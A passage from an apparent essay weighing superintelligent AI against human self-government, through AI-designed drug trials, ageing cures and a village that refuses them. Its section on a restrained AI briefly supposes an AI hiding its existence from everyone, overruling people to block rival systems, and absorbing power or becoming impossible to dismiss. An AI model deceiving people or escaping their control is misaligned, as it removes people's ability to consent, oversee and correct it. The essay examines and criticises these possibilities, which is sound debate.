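A godlike AI might deliver the pills itself by building the factories, running the clinics and persuading reluctant patients, so the sceptical argument works best against a superintelligence that only gives advice. But an AI that overcame every human obstacle to its medicines would take over much of what people who value self-government want to keep. A less powerful AI would depend more on the institutions that now fail to deliver existing cures.

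### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI tools already design drugs, which gives some evidence of how much tools can do. As of October 2026, the American drug regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, used physics simulations as well as machine learning.

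The table shows four mid-stage trials, with the results that the companies or their researchers reported.

| Drug | Condition | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | 259 | After 12 weeks, 68% of patients on one of the higher doses had improved by at least three-quarters, against 6% on placebo |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | 71 | After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by 98 ml on the highest dose and fallen by 20 ml on placebo |
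| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | 62 | Safe, but early signs of a benefit didn't last, and the company dropped the drug |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | 91 | Safe, but no better than placebo for itching or inflammation |

The result for zasocitinib is impressive. Rentosertib's is promising but uncertain, since each group in the trial had fewer than twenty patients. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that rentosertib's maker, Insilico, has begun a larger trial. It will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each, and should finish at the end of 2029. Even a perfect drug designer could not have shortened the 52 weeks of treatment, though a drug with a bigger effect might have needed fewer patients.

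It is unclear whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of them passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, a rate well above the industry average. In phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 40 percent passed, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a larger difference in phase II, with 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advancing against 29 percent across the industry. Both phase II comparisons are compatible with AI-designed drugs having a real advantage or none. The 40 percent figure came from only ten drugs, so one more success would have raised it to 50 percent. Insilico's own chief scientist, Ren Feng, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate because too few have finished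 late-stage trials.

So far AI has helped most with designing molecules. At the conference where Ren spoke, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said that researchers have good computer models of proteins but not of patients. Regulators approve only about 12 percent of drug candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and that share has changed little in decades. Some companies now simulate whole trials on virtual patients. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions in July 2026 before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time. If simulations keep succeeding, these tools could remove part of the bottleneck by letting companies skip trials that would fail.

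### Checking a proof and checking a cure

AI has gone further in mathematics, partly because proofs can be checked much faster, without a year of observation. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had already confirmed the AI's solution to Erdős's problem when Tao reported it.

A biology result from the same year had to stop much earlier. Researchers at Stanford University organised 37,000 AI agents into a "virtual biotech" company and published the results in *Science* in September. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, the agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, which the researchers said might take human teams years. They found that drugs aimed at genes that are active mainly in one cell type and work like an on-off switch were 48 percent more likely to reach the market than drugs with broader targets.

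The agents also proposed a treatment for lung cancer that carries a poison to cells with a protein called B7-H3. They used only information from before January 2025, and a drug built on the same idea won a special status from the FDA later that year. Companies were already testing drugs of this type in patients before 2025, and the agents could have picked up the idea from published work, so this is weaker evidence than independent validation, which is what the Stanford team called it. The pattern the agents found in old trials is more interesting, but it is a correlation, and the researchers say that the proposals still need laboratory experiments and human trials.

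This is roughly what Aguirre hopes for. The agents did years of reading in a week, and people decided what to do with the results. The example makes the long delay that Bostrom expects less certain, though it doesn't show that Tool AI could end ageing.

### Declining the cure

Suppose people build the godlike AI anyway, and it offers everyone the cure without forcing it on anyone. Amodei calls a similar ideal "biological freedom", meaning that everyone should be able to choose what to become. A woman who thinks life should end at about eighty could refuse the cure, and she may seem to have lost nothing.

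The philosopher David Velleman gave a reason to doubt this in "Against the Right to Die" (1992). He pointed out that an option can harm people even if they never take it, because they become responsible for not taking it. His example was euthanasia. A frail man who can't ask to die doesn't have to justify being alive, but once he can ask, his relatives may wonder why he hasn't. A cure for ageing would instead put pressure on people to stay alive. Nobody has to justify growing old today, but the woman would have to explain to her children why she was leaving them when she could stay. An insurer might ask why it should pay to treat her hip. Her husband might take the cure, and they would have to decide what to do about their marriage when only one of them was ageing.

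Some of this pressure would be unfair, and a law could stop the insurer from applying it. But the law could do little about the children telling her that they loved her and wanted her to live.

She would also know that she could change her mind. If she caught pneumonia at eighty-three, she would have to refuse the cure again, while frightened and short of breath. Her grandmother had no such choice to make. Her own death would be more like a long fast, in which a person has to keep deciding not to eat. Some people might find such a death more meaningful because they had chosen it. But anyone who agrees with Sandel that people should accept some things as given would have lost what they valued, because their death would now be a choice.

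Other reasons for valuing mortality depend less on whether people can choose it. A woman who wants to make room for newcomers does so by dying, whether or not she could have lived longer. If half of a steady population of eight billion lived to 80 and the other half to 1,000, the shorter-lived half would have 50 million children a year and the longer-lived half only 4 million. A world that let people decline longer lives could therefore still have plenty of children, provided that enough people declined and that their children did too.

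### A village that refuses

Imagine a village whose people refuse life extension for themselves and their children because they believe each generation should give way to the next. The godlike AI does not interfere, and anyone may leave the village.

The adults are within their rights, since patients may already refuse treatment that would save them. Their children are a harder case. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about child labour, the US Supreme Court wrote that "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. Courts have since used this reasoning to order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, even though the parents could refuse blood for themselves. If a girl in the village had leukaemia and the AI could cure it, her parents' views about old age would not justify letting her die.

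Treatment for ageing can usually wait until a child grows up. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which means that adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. If the treatment works at any age, a girl of ten loses almost nothing when her parents refuse it, because she can take it at twenty-five. But she needs to know that it exists and to have enough education to live elsewhere. Her parents would also have to let her go without punishing her, which would be hard for people who think she is making a terrible mistake.

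If the treatment worked only on embryos, however, she could never undo her parents' refusal and would have to age. Treating the embryo would leave her more choices, as long as she could stop the treatment's effects later. Feinberg's principle would then favour treating her, and the village could continue only if outsiders let it make an exception.

Even with a treatment that works at any age, the village might slowly empty. Suppose each couple has two children and one child in ten leaves to be treated. After ten generations, or about 300 years, a new generation would be about 35 percent of the size of the first (0.9^10). Larger families could make up for this, as they do among the Amish, who lose some of their young people and still grow quickly.

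But people who left the village, unlike people who leave the Amish, would not eventually die. If the first generation had 1,000 children, about 650 people would have left after ten generations. Nearly all of them would still be alive, outnumbering the 350 or so children of the newest generation. A boy might get a birthday visit from an aunt who left two centuries ago and looks younger than his mother. His ancestors never had to explain death to someone like her, who had met so many of the dead and could have saved them.

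The village could survive this, since people do keep beliefs that most of the world rejects, but it could not recreate the life its founders wanted to preserve, in which everyone they knew would also grow old.

### An AI that holds back

An AI might try to preserve more of human life as it was by restraining itself. It could refuse to answer questions or cure anyone, and leave every decision to people. Even then, it would probably have to stop anyone from building a less restrained rival, which would mean overruling some people from the start.

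People would also ask a restrained AI for exceptions. If an epidemic were killing children and the AI could stop it, their parents would beg it to, and most people would think it monstrous to refuse. Later requests might concern a famine or a war. Each could be reasonable, but together they would leave people in charge of little except matters in which nobody was likely to die. Those might still include a great deal, such as elections, schools and religious disputes. A restrained AI could therefore protect self-government fairly well, but it could hardly preserve mortality, because people would ask it to prevent deaths more often than anything else.

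The AI could avoid requests for help by hiding. If nobody knew it existed, a woman with pneumonia would face the same death as her grandmother, and no child would ask why help hadn't come. But the AI would be deceiving everybody about the most important fact in their lives, and letting people die without asking whether they agreed.

An AI that openly restrained itself could still stop doing so. Pettit would say that this alone makes people unfree, and Aguirre doubts that the restraint would last. According to the subtitle of "Control Inversion", a later essay that he advertises on Keep the Future Human, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it." *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a system needs the freedom to set its own goals if it is to solve problems people can't, and that it might then set goals that are bad for people.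 Even an aligned AI might therefore not stay aligned.

The argument is hasty because an agent can choose new means without changing what it cares about. A mother who will do anything for her son wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving him. An AI that truly wanted people to govern themselves would have a similar reason to preserve that desire.

But the restraint would have to last a very long time. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, it would have about a 10 percent chance of failing within a thousand years and a 63 percent chance within ten thousand. People who expected to live for a thousand years would face the 10 percent risk in their own lifetimes.

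A ban on superintelligence has the same weakness and would probably be less reliable. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that some government or company broke it, it would also have a 63 percent chance of failing within a century. Aguirre's plan therefore needs institutions that last much longer than most treaties have, or researchers who learn to build superintelligence safely before the ban fails.

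### What people could undo

Aguirre's best argument is that people who wait keep their options. In its conclusion, Keep the Future Human says that humanity could still decide to go further later, with strong guarantees of safety and after a worldwide discussion. People who had built a godlike AI might be unable to go back. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more later, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

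Waiting is also irreversible for those who die in the meantime, as a man of eighty-five probably would if the AI were delayed until 2060. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay only if what people would learn is worth more than what those who die waiting would lose, and people who disagree about Bostrom's gamble will disagree about that too. The asymmetry is clearer for humanity as a whole, because later generations could still build the AI after a delay, while a failed launch might mean there are no later generations.

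Even a successful launch could be hard to undo. People might keep a legal right to dismiss the AI, but if it ran the farms and made the medicine that kept them young, using that right could kill them. To use it safely, they would have to keep training doctors and engineers who could work without the AI, and few societies fund skills for long when they never need them. They would also have to accept somewhat worse medicine and engineering so that these doctors and engineers could practice.

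The cure for ageing could make going back easier in one respect, because people who remembered life before the AI would live much longer. If they lived for a thousand years, a surgeon who had operated before it arrived could still be teaching five centuries later. But if only one voter in fifty were under twenty, the electorate might not want to change anything, and it would almost certainly never vote to give up the cure.
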